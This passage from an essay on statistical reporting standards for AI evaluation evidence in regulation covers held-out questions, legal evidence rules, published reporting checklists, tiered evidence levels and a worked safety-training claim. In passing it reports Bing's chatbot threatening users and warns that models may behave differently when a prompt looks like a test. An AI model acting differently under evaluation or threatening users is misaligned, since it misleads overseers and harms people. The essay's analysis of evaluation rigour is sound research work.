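|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

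On the 100-question eval, the rule removes an upward bias of 4.4 points but adds roughly 5 points of standard error. Counting bias and noise together, the typical error would be under 7 points for the evaluator who reused all the questions and 10 points for the one who held out a quarter. The held-out score is still easier to defend, because its confidence interval reflects its error, which is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But it is too imprecise for most comparisons. At the team's rate of disagreement, two models scored on 25 questions would have to differ by about 22 points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

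Using so many questions for tuning doesn't help much either. With 75 questions and the same rate of disagreement, an evaluator can reliably distinguish two prompts only if they differ by about 13 points. Differences that large usually come from faults such as unreadable answers, which show up quickly. A fault that spoils half the answers will appear in the first five questions 97% of the time.

For a small eval, it is therefore better to fix obvious faults using the handful of exploratory questions, skip the fine-tuning, and keep the other 95 questions for the score, which then has a standard error of 5.1 points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows for this. It explains in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. Its example is a very large eval, which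 wouldn't need 70–80% of its questions for tuning, but the same reasoning applies to a small one.

If a program does the tuning, the evaluator can avoid most of the trade-off by rotating the questions. The evaluator divides them into five parts, tunes on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test once. Every question then counts toward the score, and the standard error returns to about 5 points. The score measures the tuning method rather than a single prompt, because each round may produce a different prompt. This doesn't work for someone who tunes by hand, because they remember the questions they have already read.

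Questions that share a source have to be in the same set, however the evaluator splits them. If one version of a mathematics problem is in the tuning set and a near-copy is in the final set, the final score is no longer independent of the tuning.

### Evidence rules from outside AI

Governments had rules for scientific evidence long before they had rules for AI. Four of them deal with uncertainty directly:

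| Rule | Whom it binds | When it would apply to an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Information Quality guidelines (2002) | US federal agencies | When an agency publishes or endorses the evaluation |
| Order on "gold standard science" (May 2025) | US federal agencies | When an agency produces the evaluation or uses it in a decision |
| *Daubert* (1993) | US federal courts and many state courts | When an expert witness relies on the evaluation |
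| EFSA's uncertainty guidance (2018) | The European Food Safety Authority's own assessors | Never directly |

The White House budget office's Information Quality guidelines, issued under a law from 2000, require federal agencies to use sound statistical methods and, where appropriate, disclose sources of error. Information with a clear and substantial effect on important public or private decisions must also be transparent enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce it. For an analysis, this means that the same methods applied to the same data would give similar results. Publishing an AI evaluation's saved answers and code could meet this requirement, even if new questions or a new training run would give a different result.

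These guidelines cover the model evaluations that NIST publishes, such as its April 2026 assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not a company's own safety report. Anyone affected can ask NIST for a correction, but a refusal is hard to challenge because a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that the law gives the public no right to accurate information.

The 2025 executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* defines gold standard science by nine properties, including reproducibility and openness about error and uncertainty. When agencies use scientific information in decisions, their staff must document the uncertainties and how they propagate through any models used in the analysis. For an AI evaluation, that would mean showing how uncertainty in the test score affects the conclusion. For instance, an agency that classified a model by its time horizon would have to explain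 how an interval from 5 to 66 hours affects the classification. The order creates no rights that outsiders can enforce in court. NIST uses the phrase "gold-standard science" in its notice on AI 800-2, so the agency evidently regards benchmark testing as part of the same effort.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Judges can consider factors such as the method's "known or potential rate of error", whether anyone has tested it, and whether other experts accept it. They weigh these factors flexibly, and no particular error rate rules evidence out. Under a 2023 amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the reliability requirements.

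An expert might testify that new safety training made a model safer, citing a paired test that was significant at the 5% level, but the error rate for that claim can be far above 5%. Suppose the seed noise is 1 point, the eval has 2,000 questions, and the two models disagree on 16% of them. If each recipe was trained once and the new training has no effect, the test will still find a significant difference in either direction about 29% of the time. A lawyer who asked for the method's known error rate, which is a factor under *Daubert*, would reveal that the training runs needed to estimate it were missing. However, state courts in California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, don't follow *Daubert* and mainly ask whether experts in the field generally accept a new scientific method.

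The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks such as pesticide residues. Its guidance has no legal force for AI, but it would be the most demanding standard for an evaluation to meet. Assessors must identify the sources of uncertainty and state their combined effect on the conclusion, as a probability where possible. EFSA assigns probability ranges to its verbal terms, so "very likely" means 90–95% and "likely" means 66–90%.

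For the model that scored 42% against a tier of 50%, assessors would first consider the 100 questions alone, which give a probability of about 95% that the model's true score is below the tier. They would then have to account for doubts that the error bar leaves out. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that better prompting would raise the true score by 8 points, the probability falls to 86%, which is only "likely". A regulator would then know that there is about a one-in-seven chance that the model has reached the tier.

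## Setting a reporting standard for evidence cited in regulation

AI laws leave developers to choose which statistics to publish with a test result. Researchers have proposed several reporting formats that a regulator could adopt. These formats share basic items, such as the number of questions and some measure of uncertainty, but the most detailed ones don't include how many times the developer trained the model.

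### What the published proposals require

Miller's proposal fits into three small tables. One lists the number of questions in each eval and prints the standard error in parentheses under each score. For clustered questions, another adds the number of clusters. For comparisons, the last gives the difference between two models, its standard error and 95% interval, and the correlation *r* between their scores on the same questions. A reader who has *r* and the two separate standard errors can calculate the paired one:

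$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

Reporting each model's standard error and the correlation between their scores also lets readers check the arithmetic. In Miller's hypothetical HumanEval results, the models have standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points and a correlation of 0.64. These values give a paired standard error of 2.6 points, not the 2.1 in the table. The 3.1-point difference between the models isn't significant with either value.

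Miller's tables have no column for the number of answers per question, the prompts the developer tried, or the number of training runs. A research paper can supply these details in its text, but a regulator who sees only the tables can't tell whether a company picked the best of ten prompts.

STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used for their audit, covers far more. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A report earns half a point for uncertainty if it gives a measure such as a confidence interval, with its confidence level, and the full point if it also gives the number of evaluation runs. Other criteria cover the number of questions, the prompts and tools, the sampling settings, the limits on time or tokens, and whether the developer set its pass mark before running the test.

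STREAM lets the developer choose the measure of uncertainty, so a developer can earn full credit for an interval that leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. One of the paper's own example answers seems to do this. It describes an invented AI model that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another passage gives the same average with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and 1.96 × 8.2/√10 is about 5 points, so the interval apparently covers only variation between runs on the same questions. The best run scored 68.8%, seven questions above the average, which implies a test of about 32 questions. An interval that also covered performance on similar questions would be about ±8 points.

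STREAM also gives every criterion the same weight. A report loses one point for omitting error bars on the model's score, the same as for not describing its human graders.

*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research organization RAND, covers both running and reporting evaluations, with sections on design, implementation, execution and documentation. Its intended readers include developers with duties under the EU's AI Act. According to McCaslin and colleagues, its reporting measures include preregistering the analysis, specifying the prompting techniques and compute budget, and giving baseline scores for comparison.

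An earlier RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) lists sample sizes, random seeds, statistical significance and power among its standards for internal validity. The seeds in an evaluation are usually those used to generate the model's answers, not those used in training.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes furthest in addressing unreported attempts. It says evaluators should record each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including for settings they discarded. With this record, a reader can count the variants tried and estimate how much of the best result was due to luck.

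| Item | Miller | STREAM | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of questions and clusters | Number of questions, and how the developer chose any subset | Power calculation where possible |
| Uncertainty | Standard error, and a 95% interval for differences | Any suitable measure | Standard error, confidence interval or credible interval |
| Repeated answers | Recommended, but not in the tables | Number of runs, for full credit | Several tries per question |
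| Elicitation | Not covered | Prompts, tools, settings and resource limits | The same, plus changes and discarded settings |
| Plan fixed in advance | Not covered | State whether the developer preregistered what would overturn its conclusions | Best practice |
| Training seeds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

These formats omit training seeds because they describe tests of finished models. STREAM has a criterion for "ablations", but uses the word to mean changes in test conditions, such as removing a tool. The omission of seeds matters when a developer says that a new training method made a model safer, but not when someone is deciding whether to release a particular model.

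### Three levels of evidence

The standard below combines these proposals with the sources of noise measured in earlier sections. No regulator has adopted it. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

| Level | Use of the result | What the report must contain | Cost of relying on a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asking a developer for records or more tests | Number of independent units, and a 95% interval with a note of which noise it covers | Some staff time |
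| Decision | Deciding whether a duty applies or whether a model may be released | Repeated answers, allowance for clustering, set-up checks, and a record of all variants tried | A dangerous model released, or a safe one held back |
| Method | Accepting that a training method works in general | Several training seeds per recipe, a plan fixed in advance, and independent replication | Many developers rely on a method that doesn't work |

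The requirements rise with the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is true, *c*<sub>F</sub> the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *c*<sub>M</sub> the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>F</sub> and ignoring it has an expected cost of *pc*<sub>M</sub>, so acting is better when

$$p>\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}$$

A regulator needs only a low probability of danger to open an inquiry. If missing a real danger would do 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary inquiry, a 5% probability is enough. The regulator still needs to know the sample size, because one harmful answer to 10 prompts is much weaker evidence than 100 harmful answers to 1,000.

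Mistakes in either direction are serious when the result decides a release. If they are equally serious, the regulator should follow whichever conclusion is more likely to be true, and a biased test could easily change which one looks more likely. The developer chooses the prompts, the grader and the run it reports, and it has an interest in the outcome. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an AI agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they used. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. A developer close to a limit could therefore get below it by choosing which run to publish.

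The other requirements at this level deal with errors that collecting more answers can't remove. Qiu found that near-copies of the same question can make an interval far too narrow, and in Messing's safety test the choice of judge mattered more than the prompt wording. A developer that wants an exemption should also have to show that even the less favorable end of the interval meets the limit.

A claim about a training method can influence developers who had no part in the experiment, and some may replace a working safeguard with the method. If relying on a false claim would do nine times as much harm as ignoring a true one, a regulator should endorse the method only if the claim is at least 90% likely to be true.

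Four training seeds per recipe are a sensible minimum, because an exact rank test with only three per recipe can't reach significance at the 5% level. Noisy training may require many more. Fixing the plan in advance prevents a team from choosing the outcome measure after seeing the results. Replication by another team can reveal problems that affect all of the original team's runs, such as a faulty grader or code that happened to work unusually well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws a similar lesson from replication failures in other fields, and grades studies by how transparent and repeatable they are.

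How strong a test needs to be depends on the decision it is used to justify. A single worrying result on 50 prompts can justify a request for the developer's records, but a reassuring result from the same test can't justify an exemption. If it could, a developer could avoid a duty by testing its model as little as possible.

### A worked form for a safety-training claim

Suppose a company tells a regulator that its new safety-training method cuts harmful answers from 6% to 3%. The company trained one model with the old method and one with the new, then gave both the same 200 prompts. The first model gave 12 harmful answers and the second gave 6.

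These totals don't show whether the two models differ significantly. If the new model failed only on prompts that the old one also failed, the sign test gives *p* = 0.03. If they failed on entirely different prompts, it gives *p* = 0.24. The company has to supply the results for each prompt to settle this. Its completed form might look like this:

| Item | Company's entry | Consequence for the claim |
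|---|---|---|
| Claim | The method halves harmful answers | Needs evidence at the method level |
| Training runs | One per method, from the same pretrained checkpoint | No estimate of seed noise |
| Prompts | 200, from 40 scenarios in five wordings each | Worth about 91 independent prompts |
| Answers per prompt | One | Answer noise can't be separated from question noise |
| Harmful answers | Both models on 4 prompts, only the old one on 8, only the new one on 2 | A difference of 3.0 points |
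| 95% interval for the difference | −1.6 to +7.6 points, covering question and answer noise | Includes zero |
| Grader | One language model, with no human check | Could favor one model's style |
| Prompt variations | One system prompt | No evidence that the gap survives rewording |
| Variants tried | Four versions of the new safety data, of which this was the best | The reduction is probably too large |
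| Plan fixed in advance | None | The company could choose what to report |
| Independent replication | None | No evidence from other teams or models |

The interval comes from the paired formula. The models disagree on 10 of the 200 prompts, so the per-prompt differences have a variance of about 0.049. The standard error would be 1.6 points if the prompts were independent. If the differences for prompts from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. Multiplying by its square root raises the standard error to 2.3 points.

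The word "halves" makes the result sound more certain than it is. With the same allowance for clustering, the 95% interval for the ratio of the new model's rate of harmful answers to the old model's runs from about 0.17 to 1.48. The new model's rate could therefore be anywhere from 83% lower to 48% higher.

Picking the best of four versions also exaggerates the reduction. Even if all four were equally safe, the one with the fewest harmful answers would be about 1.1 points below their average because of luck in the prompts and answers. That gap is more than a third of the claimed reduction, and clustering or seed noise would widen it.

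Seed noise could be larger still. If it were as large as the 3.4 points in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, two models trained by the same method would differ by at least 3 points about half the time. It is probably smaller than that, because a rate of 3% can't fall by much, but the company hasn't measured it.

AISI advises evaluators to make their conclusions readable for policymakers without leaving out technical detail. The form can do this by ending with a summary that the company may use in public:

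> In one test of 200 prompts, a model trained with the new method gave 6 harmful answers and a model trained without it gave 12. The difference could be due to chance. The company did one training run with each method, and it chose the new version from four it had tried.

The entries justify an inquiry, and the regulator could start by asking for the results of the other three versions. The entries don't justify relaxing a safeguard or recommending the method to other developers. The table shows what further data would permit if they confirmed the 3-point reduction.

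| Further data | What the company could then claim |
|---|---|
| Five answers to each of the 200 prompts | The new model gives fewer harmful answers to these prompts |
| About 430 independent prompts, with several wordings and judges and a human check | The new model gives fewer harmful answers to prompts of this kind |
| About 630 independent prompts for the new model, with the same checks | Its rate on such prompts is below a limit of 5% |
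| Five new training runs per method and 2,000 independent prompts, under a plan fixed in advance | The method reduces harmful answers in models trained from this checkpoint |
| The same experiment by other teams with other pretrained models | The method works more generally |

Collecting several answers to each prompt takes the least work, and five per prompt would bring the standard error for these exact prompts to 0.7 points or less. The sample sizes of 430 and 630 prompts each give an 80% chance of success if the true rates are 6% and 3%. If the company keeps writing five wordings per scenario, it will need about 940 prompts from 188 scenarios to match 430 independent prompts.

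The 5% limit is a hypothetical release rule. The company's current test can't show that the new model meets it. Even if the prompts are independent, six harmful answers in 200 give a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of almost 6%. Neither the old model nor the training seed is relevant to whether the new model meets the rule.

Five training runs per method are enough only if the seed noise is about 1 point. The standard error would then be about 0.8 points, and a 3-point reduction would have an interval from roughly 1 to 5 points. With a seed noise of 2 points, the company would need nine or ten runs per method. It should therefore measure the noise in a few runs of the old method before finalizing its plan. The new runs must also exclude the model that won the comparison of four versions.

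### Can a high standard delay regulation?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments neglect some risks when they demand too much evidence before regulating. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more proof to delay action. They also argue that the available evidence on AI is biased toward harms that are easy to measure, and that companies disclose it selectively. They cite Microsoft, which published no report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

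This is a strong objection to any rule that lets a regulator act only on evidence at the method level. Most of that evidence would have to come from the developers, who could prevent regulation by not running the experiments. The objection is much weaker when the required evidence depends on the action. Casper and colleagues want regulators to start with measures that help them find and study risks, and the researchers they criticize want a high standard for "highly committal policy". These positions are compatible if duties to test models, keep records and report incidents don't depend on a test result.

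A reporting standard for test results doesn't cover harms that no current test measures. Casper and colleagues contrast open prejudice in a model's answers, which is easy to detect, with subtler associations that remain after training has removed the open prejudice. Under the standard, regulators would see a result with an uncertainty interval for the open prejudice and nothing for the subtler associations. They need other evidence for harms that tests don't measure, such as incident reports.

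### What if a developer can train the model only once?

Developers can afford to train their largest models only once. They can still provide evidence at the inquiry or decision level, because they can test a finished model more thoroughly without retraining it. Having only one training run becomes a problem when a company attributes the model's behavior to part of its training.

The company could repeat the experiment with smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training, but either change can alter the answer. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. To measure how much of its training data a model reveals, researchers often train a finished model on the same examples several times, as a lower-compute substitute for pretraining. This method overestimates the privacy risk, because a model that sees an example only once, early in pretraining, has usually forgotten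 it by the end.

Comparing released models that did and didn't use the method requires no new training, but the models also differ in other ways. König and colleagues warn about release dates in particular. Newer models tend to have both newer architectures and training data better suited to the benchmarks, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other.

This objection holds for the largest models, because nobody can currently afford method-level evidence about a full-size pretraining run. The company can still report how its large model behaved and, separately, what the method did in repeated smaller runs. It shouldn't combine these findings into a claim that the method made the large model safer, and the cost of the missing experiment doesn't justify accepting that claim without it.

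### Error bars on a bad test

A confidence interval reflects only the sources of noise included in its calculation. If the company's judge misses half of all harmful answers, the true rates are 12% and 6%, and adding prompts would only estimate the wrong rates more precisely. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected general ability. The international network warns that models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. It asks evaluators to report any answers in which a model mentions being tested, though the absence of such answers doesn't rule the problem out.

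No statistical requirement can answer this objection. McCaslin and colleagues accept the same limit for STREAM, which covers only reporting, so a clear account of a badly flawed evaluation would score full marks. Reporting can still make flaws easier to find. STREAM's criteria include an example question, an explanation of how the test relates to a specific threat, and the results that would overturn the developer's conclusions. A regulator should add all three to the form at the decision level.

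The objection is also a poor reason to leave out the interval, because hiding a test's noise doesn't make the test more valid. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, argues that even bad evaluations provide some information, especially if the people who receive the results understand what the test measured. That argument supports using imperfect tests for inquiries, but not for exempting a developer from a duty.

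### Publishing results without publishing dangerous questions

Details of a test about biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. STREAM therefore allows developers to redact parts of example questions. Developers can also leave sensitive details out of the report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms in the report what it has seen.

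The statistical entries rarely need such protection. A company can even publish its results for each prompt, using code numbers for the prompts and scenarios and a 1 or 0 for each answer. Outsiders could then run paired and clustered analyses without seeing any prompt.

The concern is justified for the content of questions and for the methods testers used to get around safeguards. The public has to rely on the independent body for those, so the report should name it and state what it checked. A statement that an institute received the documents is much weaker than a statement that it regraded a sample of answers.

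### Serious risks that are not statistically significant

Suppose an update raises the number of answers that give real help with a weapon from 2 to 6 in 200 prompts. An exact test gives a *p* of about 0.3, so a regulator who relied on statistical significance would treat the update as harmless. But if the analyst assumes beforehand that every rate is equally likely, the probability that the true rate rose is about 90%. If missing a real increase would do ten times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the regulator should delay the release whenever the probability of an increase is above 9%.

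A record with no failures can mislead in the same way. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it was destroyed during launch, and that these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. By the formula for a test with no failures, nine safe flights are compatible with a failure risk of up to 28% per flight.

This objection rules out using *p* < 0.05 as the trigger for regulatory action, so the three levels require intervals but set no significance threshold. At the decision level, the regulator should compare the highest plausible true rate with the limit. For the updated model, six answers in 200 give a 95% interval from 1.4% to 6.4%, so a developer required to keep the rate below 2% has not shown that it does.

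An average rate can also hide how severe the failures are. Researchers at Princeton University want reports to include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, because a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent harmless ones. STREAM suggests publishing a model's highest score alongside its average, because one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. The highest score tends to rise with more tries, so two models' highest scores are comparable only if both had the same number of tries.
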